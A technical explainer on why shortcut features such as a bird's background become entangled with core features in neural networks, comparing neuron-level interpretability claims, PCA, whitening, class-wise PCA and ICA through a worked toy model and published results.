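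If contamination is common, removing the correlation from the training data would not guarantee that the features end up in separate units. Zhang and colleagues note that their model still contains a subspace free of background features, but finding it without knowing the features in advance is an open problem. They also conjecture that pretraining on varied data keeps the uncorrelated features but arranges them so that a linear classifier can tell them apart. That would fit Darbinyan and colleagues' results for DINOv2, where a linear classifier was accurate even though the units appeared to be mixed.

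### More features than units

Features may also share units because the network represents more features than it has units, so their directions have to overlap. This explanation is called superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the Alignment Forum, distinguishes it from polysemanticity, the observation that a single unit responds to several unrelated concepts. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, from the Transformer Circuits Thread, takes the superposition view and describes each neuron's activation as contributing to several features.

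The simplest case is three features in two units. The best arrangement places their directions 120 degrees apart. If only one feature is present, reading along its own direction gives 1, and reading along either of the others gives −½, which a ReLU turns into 0. If two features are present at once, the reading for each is 1 − ½ = ½. Packing features this way therefore causes little error if they rarely occur together and a lot if they often do.

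Shortcuts are poorly suited to this kind of packing. Water appears in 95% of the waterbird images, so a network with too few units would have less interference if it paired the bird with something that seldom appears beside it. Superposition may add further features to a unit, but the gradient better explains why the bird and its usual background share one.

### The dispute over "clean" neurons

In late 2026, several researchers challenged the idea that units are badly mixed. In October, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, by Cammarata at the interpretability company Goodfire, gave estimates from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model. Cammarata counted each neuron's positive and negative activations as two "poles". About 90% of poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood.

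Cammarata attributes most apparent mixing to "recursive generalisation", in which a neuron adds new features during training, each an extension of an earlier one. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata also reinterprets a famous neuron in the image network InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars, arguing that both contain a V shape. According to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, a later revision of the essay clarifies that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which have the V shape in common.

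Cammarata also gives evidence against superposition. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret. Changing the architecture while keeping the model size and training data the same raised that share to 99–100%. If lack of space had caused the mixing, a network of the same size should still have shown it.

Much of the apparent progress in interpreting neurons comes from better tools and a different standard. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI counted about 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL as interpretable. *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a sample of 500 neurons from the same model. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, welcomes the work but says that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable.

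IBTimes UK reported in *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but thinks the essay is too loose about what counts as a single meaning. He also thinks several of its examples still look polysemantic. Cammarata partly concedes the point about definitions, writing in a footnote that the share of neurons with one job depends on how far down the weak activations one looks and on what counts as "one thing".

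Two follow-up studies use causal tests, so they depend less on a reader's judgement. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) grouped the roles that each neuron plays in another Qwen model by the other neurons it interacts with. Most neurons had only one role or one that far outweighed the rest, though some were "genuinely polysemantic".

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds to the model's output. They found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, is active both in text about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in text about who wrote the fourth Gospel. These inputs have little in common, but the neuron adds the name "John"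 in both cases.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons give as sparse a description of a language model as sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to find better directions than the neurons themselves. But a description can be sparse, using only a few neurons, even if each of those neurons responds to two features.

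### Could a clean neuron carry a shortcut?

These studies mostly concern language models and test whether a neuron mixes unrelated concepts. A bird and its usual background are related, at least in the training data. A shortcut would therefore often count as an offshoot, though this is an inference from the definitions.

Cammarata's essay describes a neuron for Donald Trump that also responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people connected with him. The essay treats these as related things, not as separate functions. The hat is related to Trump because the two often appear together, just as water appears with waterbirds. If a network had to recognise Trump in photographs, the hat would be a shortcut.

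Shone and Dunlap's output test would not detect it either, because a shortcut involves two different inputs that lead to the same answer. A neuron that fires for both ducks and open water, and adds "waterbird" to the output each time, contributes a single concept, as the "John" neuron does.

The toy unit c + 0.9s shows how such a neuron could appear to detect only the bird. With a ReLU, it fires for every waterbird and no landbird, so the description "waterbird" perfectly predicts when it is active. But its activation is 1.9 for a waterbird on water and 0.1 for a waterbird on land. Its dependence on the background shows only as a weaker response to waterbirds on land, which are 2.5% of the examples.

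Tigges and colleagues found that removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each pass raised their model's average loss by only 2.9%, and they treat the strongest activations as the most important. In the toy unit, removing weak activations could delete the response to every waterbird on land. Average loss would barely rise, for the same reason that average accuracy hides poor accuracy on the worst group. Chew and Wang's test would reveal the problem because it changes the background while keeping the object fixed.

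## Why does PCA separate them only in part?

A unit that computes c + 0.9s mixes the core and spurious features, but a weighted combination of several units (a direction in the representation) may still isolate one of them. Principal component analysis (PCA) is the standard way to look for such directions without labels. It finds those along which the representation varies most. In the toy model, these directions mix the two features equally, even if each original unit encoded only one.

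### How PCA works

PCA first subtracts each unit's average from its values and then computes the covariance matrix, Σ. Entry (i, j) is the average product of the centred values of units i and j, so the diagonal holds the units' variances. The first principal component is the direction with the largest variance. Each later component is the direction with the largest variance among those perpendicular to all earlier components, until there are as many components as units.

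These directions are the eigenvectors of Σ, which means that multiplying one of them by Σ changes only its length:

Σv = λv.

The eigenvalue λ is the variance along v. The values of any two components are uncorrelated.

Using all the components loses no information, because PCA only rotates the axes. But people usually keep the first few components, which hold most of the variance, and drop the rest as noise.

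### PCA on the toy model

Suppose one unit holds c and another holds s. Both have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9, so

Σ = [[1, 0.9], [0.9, 1]].

Multiplying (1, 1) by this matrix gives (1.9, 1.9), and multiplying (1, −1) gives (0.1, −0.1). The eigenvalues are therefore 1.9 and 0.1, and the components are

first component = (c + s)/√2, with 95% of the variance

second component = (c − s)/√2, with 5% of the variance.

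These are the same evenly mixed directions that a 45-degree rotation of the units produces. The table shows their values in each group.

| Group | Share of data | First component | Second component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 47.5% | 1.41 | 0 |
| Waterbird on land | 2.5% | 0 | 1.41 |
| Landbird on water | 2.5% | 0 | −1.41 |
| Landbird on land | 47.5% | −1.41 | 0 |

As with the rotation, the first component alone cannot classify the minority groups.

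No adjustment to PCA can avoid this, because its components are uncorrelated by construction, while c and s have a correlation of 0.9. Balancing the groups removes the correlation, but then Σ has 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere, so every direction has the same variance and the choice of axes is arbitrary. PCA recovers the features only if their variances also differ. For example, if s is twice as strong as c in balanced data, their variances are 4 and 1, and the components are exactly s and c.

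Even that result depends on the features lying along perpendicular directions. Suppose the first unit holds c and the second holds c + s. On balanced data, the first component is then about 1.38c + 0.85s, which mixes the two features even though they are uncorrelated. *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks* (Dey, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) may describe a case of this effect. Dey and colleagues built a bank of filters that respond to stripes, and varied the stripes' frequency, angle and phase. PCA recovered frequency and phase but missed angle, whether they kept three components or six, while independent component analysis recovered all three. They suggest that PCA may have missed angle because it requires perpendicular axes. They identified the dimensions by looking at generated images, which they acknowledge invites confirmation bias.

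PCA also does not use any alignment between features and units, because rotating the units changes the coordinates of the principal components but not what they measure. It therefore loses useful information in ResNet-50, where the bird and background features align with the units to some degree.

### When the spurious feature has more variance

A stronger background makes the first component worse. If s reaches its unit at twice the strength of c, the training data give

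first component ≈ 0.42c + 1.81s,

with 97% of the variance. Its sign always matches the background, so a classifier that used only this component would rely entirely on the shortcut.

There is some evidence that networks give easy features more variance. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) describes models trained on one hard feature, the parity of a sum, together with one to four easy ones. The easy features always occupied at least the first two principal components, and adding more easy features pushed the hard one into later components. Dropping the top components harmed predictions of the easy feature sooner than predictions of the hard one. Lampinen (2025) warns in *Representation biases* that PCA can therefore give a strongly biased picture of what a system represents.

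Spurious features are not always easier to learn than generalising ones, but Fazla and Hashemi found that a network's scores for the backgrounds in Waterbirds settled sooner than its scores for the birds. So the top principal components of a Waterbirds representation might well contain a lot of background information.

### PCA on Waterbirds

Darbinyan and colleagues tested this on the three pretrained networks from their unit-selection experiment by training a linear classifier on the first 20 principal components of each representation. For ResNet-50, worst-group accuracy fell from 60.2% to 51.3%, while average accuracy fell only from 83.1% to 81.7%. The 20 components therefore kept most of what the classifier needed for typical images but lost much of what it needed for the hardest group. Darbinyan and colleagues conclude that the principal components of the original representation usually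 contain spurious features.

They then tried to separate the features with labels. Their method uses an autoencoder, a network that learns to turn its input into a code and then reconstruct the input from the code. Here both steps are linear. The encoder turns the representation z into three lists of numbers:

- z_y, the label part, from which a linear layer predicts the kind of bird
- z_b, the background part, from which another linear layer predicts land or water
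- z_n, the remainder, which holds whatever else the reconstruction needs.

Together, the three parts have as many entries as z. Training minimises a sum of four terms:

label error + background error + 10 × ‖reconstruction − z‖ + 50 × HSIC(z_y, z_b).

The first two are ordinary classification losses. The third keeps the encoder from discarding information. The last uses the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion, a measure of statistical dependence that can detect non-linear relationships as well as correlations. This loss penalises the label part for containing anything predictable from the background part.

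These terms would conflict on the original training data. In the toy model, z_y has to predict c and z_b has to predict s, but c and s are strongly correlated, so the two parts cannot be both accurate and independent. Darbinyan and colleagues therefore repeated images from the smaller groups until all four groups were the same size. Bird and background are then unrelated, so the parts can be both accurate and independent. However, repetition adds no new birds, and each of the 55 waterbirds on land has to appear about 64 times to match the 3,518 landbirds on land.

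The method needs a background label for every training image, but not the masks that the unit-selection experiment used. The table gives worst-group accuracy for classifiers trained on different inputs.

| Classifier input | ResNet-50 | RegNetY | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole representation | 60.2% | 83.5% | 88.5% |
| Its first 20 principal components | 51.3% | 74.6% | 80.6% |
| Label part | 78.7% | 87.4% | 93.5% |
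| All principal components of the label part | 78.7% | 89.7% | 93.0% |
| First 20 principal components of the label part | 81.7% | 90.4% | 94.0% |
| Whole representation, balanced training data | 82.9% | 94.1% | 94.6% |

With ResNet-50, the label part alone raised worst-group accuracy by 18.5 points, and reducing it to 20 components added another 3, so most of the gain came from the supervised step. The final result is close to the 82.9% in the last row, which Darbinyan and colleagues treat as an upper bound. They obtained that figure by training on four fifths of the balanced test set and testing on the remaining fifth, five times over. The standard deviation between runs was 3.9 points, which is too large to tell whether a small gap remains. The bound is also not a strict limit, since the 20 components of the label part had a higher average accuracy, 93.9% against 92.3%.

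The researchers were puzzled that a classifier trained on all three parts of ResNet-50's code together did about 6 points better than one trained on the original representation, since the code should contain the same information. They suggest that the encoder lost some information, which happened to include spurious features. If so, some of the label part's advantage may also come from this loss.

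### Why PCA helps after the supervised step

PCA keeps the directions with the most variance, so it helps only when those directions are also the useful ones. Darbinyan and colleagues reason that the encoder has to shrink the spurious directions to isolate the core features. Most of the variance in the label part should then belong to core features, and dropping the low-variance components should remove leftover background.

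The toy model supports this reasoning. Suppose the encoder outputs c in one entry and 0.1s in another. On the original, unbalanced data, the first principal component is about 0.996c + 0.009s, which is almost entirely c, so dropping the second component removes most of the leftover background. Otherwise, an unregularised classifier could still use the background by giving its faint entry a large weight. But PCA would not help if the leftover background were in the same direction as the bird, for example if the encoder's only output were c + 0.1s.

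Of the three networks, only ResNet-50 gives clear evidence that PCA removed leftover spurious information. For DINOv2, the gain from 93.5% to 94.0% is within the variation between runs. For RegNetY, PCA raised accuracy by 3 points, but 2.3 of those points appeared when Darbinyan and colleagues kept every component. Keeping every component removes no feature and only centres the data and changes the axes, so that gain probably reflects how the fitting procedure behaves when many different classifiers fit the training data perfectly. Dropping components added only 0.7 points, which is also within the variation between runs.

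RegNetY's label part also did no better than the best selection of its original units, which had reached 88.0%. Darbinyan and colleagues infer that RegNetY's features were already disentangled. But its best result with the autoencoder is almost 4 points below that of a classifier trained on balanced data, so either the separation was incomplete or the encoder lost some useful information.

The paper gives no rule for choosing 20 components. It plots worst-group accuracy against the number of features kept, and reports accuracy on the test set. Waterbirds has a separate validation set of 1,199 images, but the paper does not describe using it for this choice. If the researchers chose 20 after seeing the test results, the 3-point gain for ResNet-50 is probably somewhat too high. But they used the same number for all three networks, which limits how closely they could have fitted it to any one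 network.

### Rescaling the components instead of dropping them

If low-variance components contain useful information about the bird, another option is to keep them and make them easier for the classifier to use. Whitening does this by dividing each principal component by its standard deviation, so that all have variance 1. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) explains why the variance matters. Classifiers often include a penalty on the sum of their squared weights, and even without one, gradient descent on perfectly separable data tends towards the solution with the smallest weights. A high-variance direction needs only a small weight to change the score, so a classifier can rely on it while keeping its weights small.

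In the toy model, a classifier that outputs c and one that outputs (c + s)/2 both give scores of +1 or −1 on the majority examples, but only the first classifies the minority examples correctly.

| Classifier output | Squared weights before whitening | Squared weights after whitening |
|---|---|---|
| c | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| (c + s)/2 | 0.50 | 0.95 |

Before whitening, the mixed classifier has half the penalty of the pure one. Afterwards, the difference is only 5%, which the minority examples can more easily outweigh.

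Holstege and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and then retrained its last layer. Whitening the representation before retraining raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 points without background labels. The classifier had relied mostly on the directions with the largest variance, but after whitening, it relied mostly on directions with much less variance. The improvement did not extend to MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which negation words are the spurious feature. Holstege and colleagues suggest that negation may not be a simple, high-variance feature in that dataset. Whitening can also inflate directions that contain only noise, so they used an adjusted estimate of the variances.

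They also prove a result for noisy features, using a model with one reading of the core feature, one of the spurious feature, and more pure-noise inputs than training examples. Suppose the correlation is 0.9, as in the toy model, and the noise in each reading has a standard deviation of 0.1. After whitening, their formula gives a weight of about 0.95 to the core feature and 0.04 to the spurious one, with both measured on a scale from −1 to +1. If the standard deviation is 1 instead, the weights become 0.37 and 0.28. The spurious reading then helps to average out the noise in the core reading, and whitening does not prevent this.

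Whitening can thus make a classifier more robust without separating the features. In the toy example, the whitened components are still rescaled versions of c + s and c − s. Any rotation of them would also be white, so variance and correlation can't identify the rotation that separates c from s. Independent component analysis uses other statistical properties to choose it.

### PCA within a single class

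In the toy model, PCA isolates the background feature s when it uses images from only one class. Every waterbird has c = +1, so c has zero variance among waterbirds. The background still varies, with a variance of 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, so the first principal component is s.

Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, used class-wise PCA to search for shortcuts in all 1,000 classes of ImageNet. They started with a ResNet-50 that had been through adversarial training, which makes a network's answers resistant to small, deliberate changes to the image. For each class k, the procedure is as follows:

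1. Multiply each unit by its weight in the score for class k. The results add up to the class score, apart from a constant.
2. Take the training images of class k, subtract their average, and compute the principal components v₁, v₂, … of these weighted units.
3. Compute how much each component contributes to the class score of an image x:

α_l(x) = (sum of the entries of v_l) × (position of x along v_l).

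The class score is exactly the sum of all the components' contributions and a constant, so a component for bird feeders has a measurable effect on the score for "hummingbird".

A person still has to decide which components are spurious, because birds of one class also differ in pose, colour and size. Neuhaus and colleagues took the 128 components with the most variance in each class. For each component, they started from a plain grey image and changed it to maximise α_l. They then kept the ten components whose images the network most confidently assigned to the class.

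A machine-learning researcher then looked at each generated image, the five training images with the largest α_l, and heatmaps of all six. The researcher marked a component as spurious if the generated image mainly showed something other than the class object, the training images consistently showed that same thing, and the heatmaps mostly fell outside the class object. This took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours in total, and produced 337 spurious components. After a second person checked them, Neuhaus and colleagues kept 322, from 230 classes. Examples include bird feeders for hummingbirds, graffiti for freight cars and eucalyptus leaves for koalas.

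Perpendicular components have an advantage over single units because each has to describe a different kind of variation. In the same network, Neuhaus and colleagues compared the components with the most important single units, which *Salient ImageNet* had used. The units often duplicated one another; for "badger", for example, three of the top five had the same five top images. None of the top five units for "hummingbird" revealed the bird feeder, which PCA found. However, class-wise PCA can only find features that vary within the class. If every hummingbird photograph contained the same feeder, the feeder would have no component of its own.

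### Testing and repairing the shortcuts

To test whether these features mislead other networks, Neuhaus and colleagues built a dataset called Spurious ImageNet. For 100 of the features, each from a different class, they collected 75 photographs that show the spurious feature without the class object, such as a feeder with no hummingbird. They found candidates by ranking photographs from a collection of 9 million by α_l. Two people confirmed that the object was absent from each photograph, and at least two of four test networks had to misclassify it. Because the photographs were selected partly for causing errors, the dataset cannot be used to estimate how often such errors occur in ordinary photographs.

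The score for each class is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a random photograph of the real object gets a higher class probability than a random photograph of only the spurious feature. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 averaged 0.630. A vision transformer trained only on ImageNet averaged 0.850, and the same transformer reached 0.917 when first trained on a larger version of ImageNet with many more classes. The larger version has separate classes for some of the spurious features, including flags and bird feeders, which may have helped the network tell them apart from the real objects.

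A network can have a high AUC for a class and still rely on a shortcut. One large network scored 0.93 for "quill", yet it labelled more than 70% of the photographs of handwriting without a quill as quills. Its AUC was high because it was more confident when a quill was present. In another case, all the photographs of ice hockey without a visible puck were labelled "puck".

The repair method, SpuFix, subtracts the positive contributions of the spurious components from the class score:

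new score = old score − Σ_l max(α_l(x), 0),

where the sum covers the components marked as spurious for that class. It needs no retraining and no further labels. In the ResNet-50, it raised the average AUC from 0.630 to 0.763, while accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images fell from 57.4% to 56.8%. Neuhaus and colleagues argue that some of the lost correct answers had depended on shortcuts, since the object is often outside the cropped picture in classes such as "puck".

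The same components determined both which photographs entered the test set and what SpuFix removed, which could have inflated the improvement. Neuhaus and colleagues therefore collected 30 more photographs, covering the classes hummingbird, gondola and flagpole, without using the components or any network's predictions. The network mislabelled 21 of them before the repair and 7 afterwards, which is a large drop, though the sample is small.

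SpuFix also works on other networks, though less well. For each spurious component, Neuhaus and colleagues found the direction in each new network that varied most closely with it across the class's training images. The average AUC rose from 0.803 to 0.819 in a large convolutional network and from 0.912 to 0.914 in a transformer trained on captioned images.

These results show that PCA can find shortcuts, but isolating them is harder. To find a shortcut, PCA only needs a component that varies with the spurious feature within one class, even if that component also contains core information. In the earlier example, two units hold c and c + s. Among waterbirds, only the second unit varies, so class-wise PCA selects it. A person who looked at its top images would correctly see that it responds to water. But the unit also contains c, so removing its contribution would remove part of the evidence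 for the bird. SpuFix limits this damage by changing one class score at a time, and only when the contribution is positive, but the bird and background remain mixed in the representation.

### One component or two in a neutrino model

*Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues, 2026) compares PCA with a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a representation as a few active entries from a much longer list. The study uses PolarBERT, a transformer that estimates the direction of neutrinos from flashes of light in Antarctic ice. The IceCube detector marks a light pulse as auxiliary if it did not record the pulse in full, and such pulses are more likely to be noise. The researchers call an event clean if very few of its pulses are auxiliary, and auxiliary-dominated if almost all of them are.

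The tenth principal component of PolarBERT's 256-number summary combined clean and auxiliary activity, while the sparse autoencoder had a separate entry for each. The table gives each method's AUC for identifying three kinds of event. The matched figures compare events that are similar in other respects, such as brightness and number of pulses.

| Kind of event | Tenth component | Tenth component, matched | Autoencoder entry | Autoencoder entry, matched |
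|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.846 | 0.727 | 0.911 | 0.787 |
| Auxiliary-dominated | 0.847 | 0.845 | 0.840 | 0.854 |
| Bright | 0.848 | 0.750 | 0.532 | 0.516 |

The autoencoder was better at identifying clean events, about equal for auxiliary-dominated ones, and close to chance for bright ones.

This is weaker evidence against PCA than it appears. Clean and auxiliary-dominated events are opposite ends of one scale, the share of auxiliary pulses, and a single direction can reasonably represent a scale. This autoencoder's entries cannot be negative, so it needs two to represent both ends. The auxiliary entry was also unstable. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues trained the autoencoder four times, and an auxiliary entry passed all their checks in only one run.

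Cleanliness and brightness match c and s more closely, because they are different properties that are strongly correlated in the data. Both the principal component and the autoencoder mixed them. The autoencoder's "clean" entry also responded to brightness, and separated bright clean events from dim clean ones with an AUC of 0.821.

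## What does ICA assume, and what happens when features are correlated?

Independent component analysis (ICA) uses the shape of the data's distribution along each axis to choose among the rotations that whitening leaves open. This recovers the original features if they are statistically independent. In the toy model, c and s are independent when the groups are balanced, but not in the data that created the shortcut, where ICA returns the same mixed axes as PCA.

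### The mixing model

Hyvärinen and Oja (2000), in *Independent Component Analysis*, introduce the problem with two people talking at once in a room with two microphones. Each microphone records a weighted sum of the two voices, and the weights depend on distances that nobody has measured. The task is to recover the voices from the recordings alone. The general model is

x = As,

where x is the list of recordings, s is the list of hidden sources (not the spurious feature alone) and A is an unknown table of weights, called the mixing matrix. In a neural network, x would be the representation and the sources would be the features. If one unit holds c and another holds c + s, then A has the rows (1, 0) and (1, 1), and inverting it separates the features.

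The central assumption is that the sources are independent, which means that the value of one gives no information about the others:

P(s₁, s₂) = P(s₁) × P(s₂).

The basic method also assumes as many sources as recordings, an invertible A, no added noise and at most one Gaussian source. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey of interpretability research, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that a network's features may outnumber its units and may not be independent.

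Independence is a stronger condition than a lack of correlation. Hyvärinen and Oja illustrate the difference with two variables that take the values (0, 1), (0, −1), (1, 0) and (−1, 0) with equal probability. They are uncorrelated but not independent, because the second must be 0 whenever the first is 1 or −1. Apart from scale, these are the values of c + s and c − s on balanced data. Under PCA's criterion, that pair is as good as c and s, although only c and s are independent.

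### Why non-Gaussian shape fixes the rotation

ICA usually begins by whitening the data. If the sources are uncorrelated and have variance 1, the whitened data are a rotation of the sources (possibly with a reflection). With two sources, only one angle remains unknown.

To find the angle, ICA relies on the fact that a sum of independent variables tends to look more Gaussian than the variables themselves. The least Gaussian directions should therefore be the unmixed sources. A common measure is excess kurtosis, which for a variable z with mean 0 and variance 1 is

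kurt(z) = average of z⁴ − 3.

It is 0 for a Gaussian variable. Its lowest possible value is −2, which occurs only when z takes the values +1 and −1 equally often, as c and s do.

For a mixture of independent sources with w₁² + w₂² = 1,

kurt(w₁s₁ + w₂s₂) = w₁⁴ kurt(s₁) + w₂⁴ kurt(s₂).

The squares of the weights add up to 1, so their fourth powers add up to less than 1 unless one weight is 0. *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (Forré, 2026) uses this to prove that no mixture of independent sources, however many, has a larger absolute kurtosis than the most non-Gaussian source. Only that source, or one tied with it, reaches the maximum.

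Comon (1994), in *Independent Component Analysis, a new concept?*, defined ICA more generally, as a search for the linear transformation that makes the outputs least dependent on one another. The paper proves that this works if the sources are mutually independent, none is constant and at most one is Gaussian. Any rotation that keeps such sources independent can only reorder them or flip their signs.

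*Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis for Discrete-Time and Continuous-Time Signals* (2021) explains that the proof depends on an older result, the Darmois-Skitovich theorem. By this theorem, two weighted sums of independent variables can be independent only if every variable in both sums is Gaussian. Since c and s are not Gaussian, two axes that each mix c with s cannot be independent.

ICA cannot separate two independent Gaussian sources. After whitening, they form a cloud that looks the same from every angle, so the original axes can't be recovered from the data. ICA can still recover a single Gaussian source, because it must lie along the one direction left once the others are known.

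Even when all the conditions hold, ICA cannot determine the order, scale or sign of the sources. It could therefore recover the bird and the background perfectly without showing which is which.

### The FastICA algorithm

FastICA, which Hyvärinen and Oja describe, is a standard way to carry out the search. In the version based on kurtosis, it works as follows:

1. Centre and whiten the data.
2. Choose a random direction w of length 1.
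3. Replace w with the average of x(w·x)³, minus 3w, where w·x is the position of x along w.
4. Rescale w to length 1, and return to step 3 until its direction stops changing.

The algorithm can find components one by one, keeping each new direction perpendicular to those already found. A symmetric version updates all directions together and then makes them perpendicular to one another, so none takes priority.

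Because kurtosis uses fourth powers, a few extreme examples can dominate it. Hyvärinen and Oja therefore recommend functions that grow more slowly, such as log cosh. Using one of these changes only the update in step 3.

### The toy model with balanced data

When c and s agree in 50% of examples, they are independent and every condition of the theorem holds. PCA failed to separate c from s in the two units that hold c and c + s, even on balanced data. Whitening turns these units into a rotation of c and s, so every candidate axis has the form ac + bs with a² + b² = 1.

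The axis c is always +1 or −1, so its fourth power averages 1 and its excess kurtosis is 1 − 3 = −2. The same is true of s. The 45-degree mixture (c + s)/√2 is 0 in half of the examples and ±√2 in the other half, which gives

½ × 0 + ½ × 4 − 3 = −1.

The axes c and s are therefore the least Gaussian, and ICA selects them.

FastICA finds them quickly. Step 3 changes the weight on c from a to

a³ + 3ab² − 3a = −2a³,

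and the weight on s from b to −2b³. The ratio b/a is therefore cubed at every step. An axis that starts 30 degrees away from c is 11 degrees away after one step, 0.4 degrees after two, and 0.00002 degrees after three.

### The toy model with 95% agreement

On the original training data, c and s have a correlation of 0.9. The sum c + s has variance 3.8 and the difference c − s has variance 0.2, so the whitened axes are

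p = (c + s)/√3.8 and q = (c − s)/√0.2.

When the features agree, p is ±1.03 and q is 0. When they conflict, p is 0 and q is ±4.47. The table compares p and q with c and with the part of s that is uncorrelated with c, which is the axis perpendicular to c after whitening.

| Axis | Size when features agree (95%) | Size when they conflict (5%) | Average fourth power | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
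| c + s, whitened | 1.03 | 0 | 1.05 | −1.95 |
| c − s, whitened | 0 | 4.47 | 20 | 17 |
| c | 1 | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| s − 0.9c, whitened | 0.23 | 4.36 | 18.05 | 15.05 |

The difference c − s has the largest kurtosis because it is usually 0 and occasionally very large. Once ICA extracts it, the only perpendicular axis left is c + s. The absolute kurtoses of these two directions add up to 18.95, the highest total for any perpendicular pair, so ICA returns the same two mixed directions as PCA.

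The true features still have the lowest possible kurtosis, −2, but they are no longer perpendicular. In the whitened data,

c = 0.97p + 0.22q and s = 0.97p − 0.22q,

so the angle between them is only 26 degrees. An algorithm that requires perpendicular axes can return at most one of them.

The result depends on the version of FastICA. With kurtosis, the symmetric version settles on c + s and c − s from almost any starting point. The one-by-one version can stop at c, because |kurt| is higher at c than in nearby directions. About a third of random starting angles lead to either c or s, and the rest lead to c − s. Stopping at c would isolate the bird, but stopping at s is equally likely, and the second output would be a mixture in either case.

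*A Tutorial on Independent Component Analysis* (2014) points out that a single rotation can remove all the remaining dependence only if the mixing model is correct. According to Hyvärinen and Oja, when the model is wrong, ICA still returns the directions that look least Gaussian. These directions may be interesting, but they are not guaranteed to be the sources.

### The wrong axes are less dependent than the right ones

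ICA looks for outputs that are as independent as possible, and on this data other pairs are more independent than c and s. A better search would therefore not find c and s, even without the requirement of perpendicular axes. Mutual information measures how much one output reveals about the other. It is 0 for independent outputs, and learning the result of a fair coin toss gives 1 bit of information.

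| Pair of outputs | Mutual information | Perpendicular after whitening? |
|---|---|---|
| c and s | 0.71 bits | no |
| c + s and c − s | 0.29 bits | yes |
| c and c − s | 0.05 bits | no |
| s and c − s | 0.05 bits | no |

The last two figures are easy to check. In 95% of examples c − s is 0, which gives no information about c, and in the other 5% it determines c, which provides 1 bit, so the average is 0.05 bits.

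Hyvärinen and Oja note that ICA does not strictly need uncorrelated outputs, and that requiring them mainly simplifies the computation. Without this requirement, the last two pairs would be the best answers in the toy model. Each contains one true feature, but they tie because swapping c and s leaves the distribution of the data unchanged, so no measure of dependence could rank the bird above the background.

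Assuming something weaker than independence does not necessarily help either. *Beyond independent component analysis* (2025) extends Comon's result to sources that are only pairwise mean independent, meaning that the average of one does not depend on the value of another. The true features violate this condition, since c averages 0.9 when s = +1. But c + s and c − s satisfy it, because each averages 0 whatever the value of the other. A method built on this assumption could therefore identify the mixed axes as the sources.

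### How much correlation can ICA tolerate?

Hyvärinen and Oja say that independence need not hold exactly in practice. *A Robustness Analysis of Blind Source Separation* (2023) describes the effect of violating the assumptions as comparatively under-explored, although ICA is widely used. We can calculate this effect in the toy model. The table shows the perpendicular pair with the highest total absolute kurtosis at different levels of agreement, ignoring scale.

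| Agreement | Correlation | First output | Second output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | c | s |
| 60% | 0.2 | c − 0.10s | s − 0.10c |
| 70% | 0.4 | c − 0.21s | s − 0.21c |
| 80% | 0.6 | c + s | c − s |
| 95% | 0.9 | c + s | c − s |

Up to a correlation of about 0.5, each output is mostly one feature, minus a small amount of the other to cancel the correlation. Each output still has the right sign in all four groups. ICA switches to the fully mixed axes at about 77% agreement, when conflicts become rare enough that the high kurtosis of c − s outweighs everything else.

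*Simultaneous Estimation of Non-Gaussian Components and their Correlation Structure* (2015) also reports simulations in which ICA made more errors when the sources were linearly correlated. A method that estimated the correlations together with the sources did better than ICA on the correlated sources and about as well on independent ones.

ICA might therefore work when features are only weakly correlated. But the correlation in Waterbirds is 0.87, well above the switching point in the toy model. A strong shortcut usually needs a strong correlation, so ICA's independence assumption fails most badly for the features we most need to separate.

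### Balancing the data

Balancing the groups, by repeating the conflicting examples or giving them more weight, would make c and s independent again and allow ICA to separate them. This doesn't require retraining the network, because ICA only needs a balanced set of the network's representations.

However, finding the conflicting examples takes group labels, and anyone who has those can separate the features without ICA. Take again the two units that hold c and c + s, and average their values within three of the groups:

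- waterbirds on water: (1, 2)
- waterbirds on land: (1, 0)
- landbirds on water: (−1, 0).

Subtracting the second from the first gives (0, 2), the effect of changing the background. Subtracting the third from the first gives (2, 2), the effect of changing the bird. Halving these differences gives the two columns of A, and inverting A gives c and s exactly. The calculation works at any correlation, as long as each of these groups contains some examples. In a real network it would only be approximate, because the features may not combine by addition, but ICA also assumes that they do.

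The supervised autoencoder of Darbinyan and colleagues relied on the same labels. If ICA were applied to the autoencoder's balanced training data, it would have to find both features without using these labels, even though they were already available.

Barez and colleagues say that supervised methods need labelled data for every concept and cannot discover unknown features. ICA is attractive mainly because it might find a shortcut nobody has thought of, but researchers cannot balance a dataset against a feature they have not identified.

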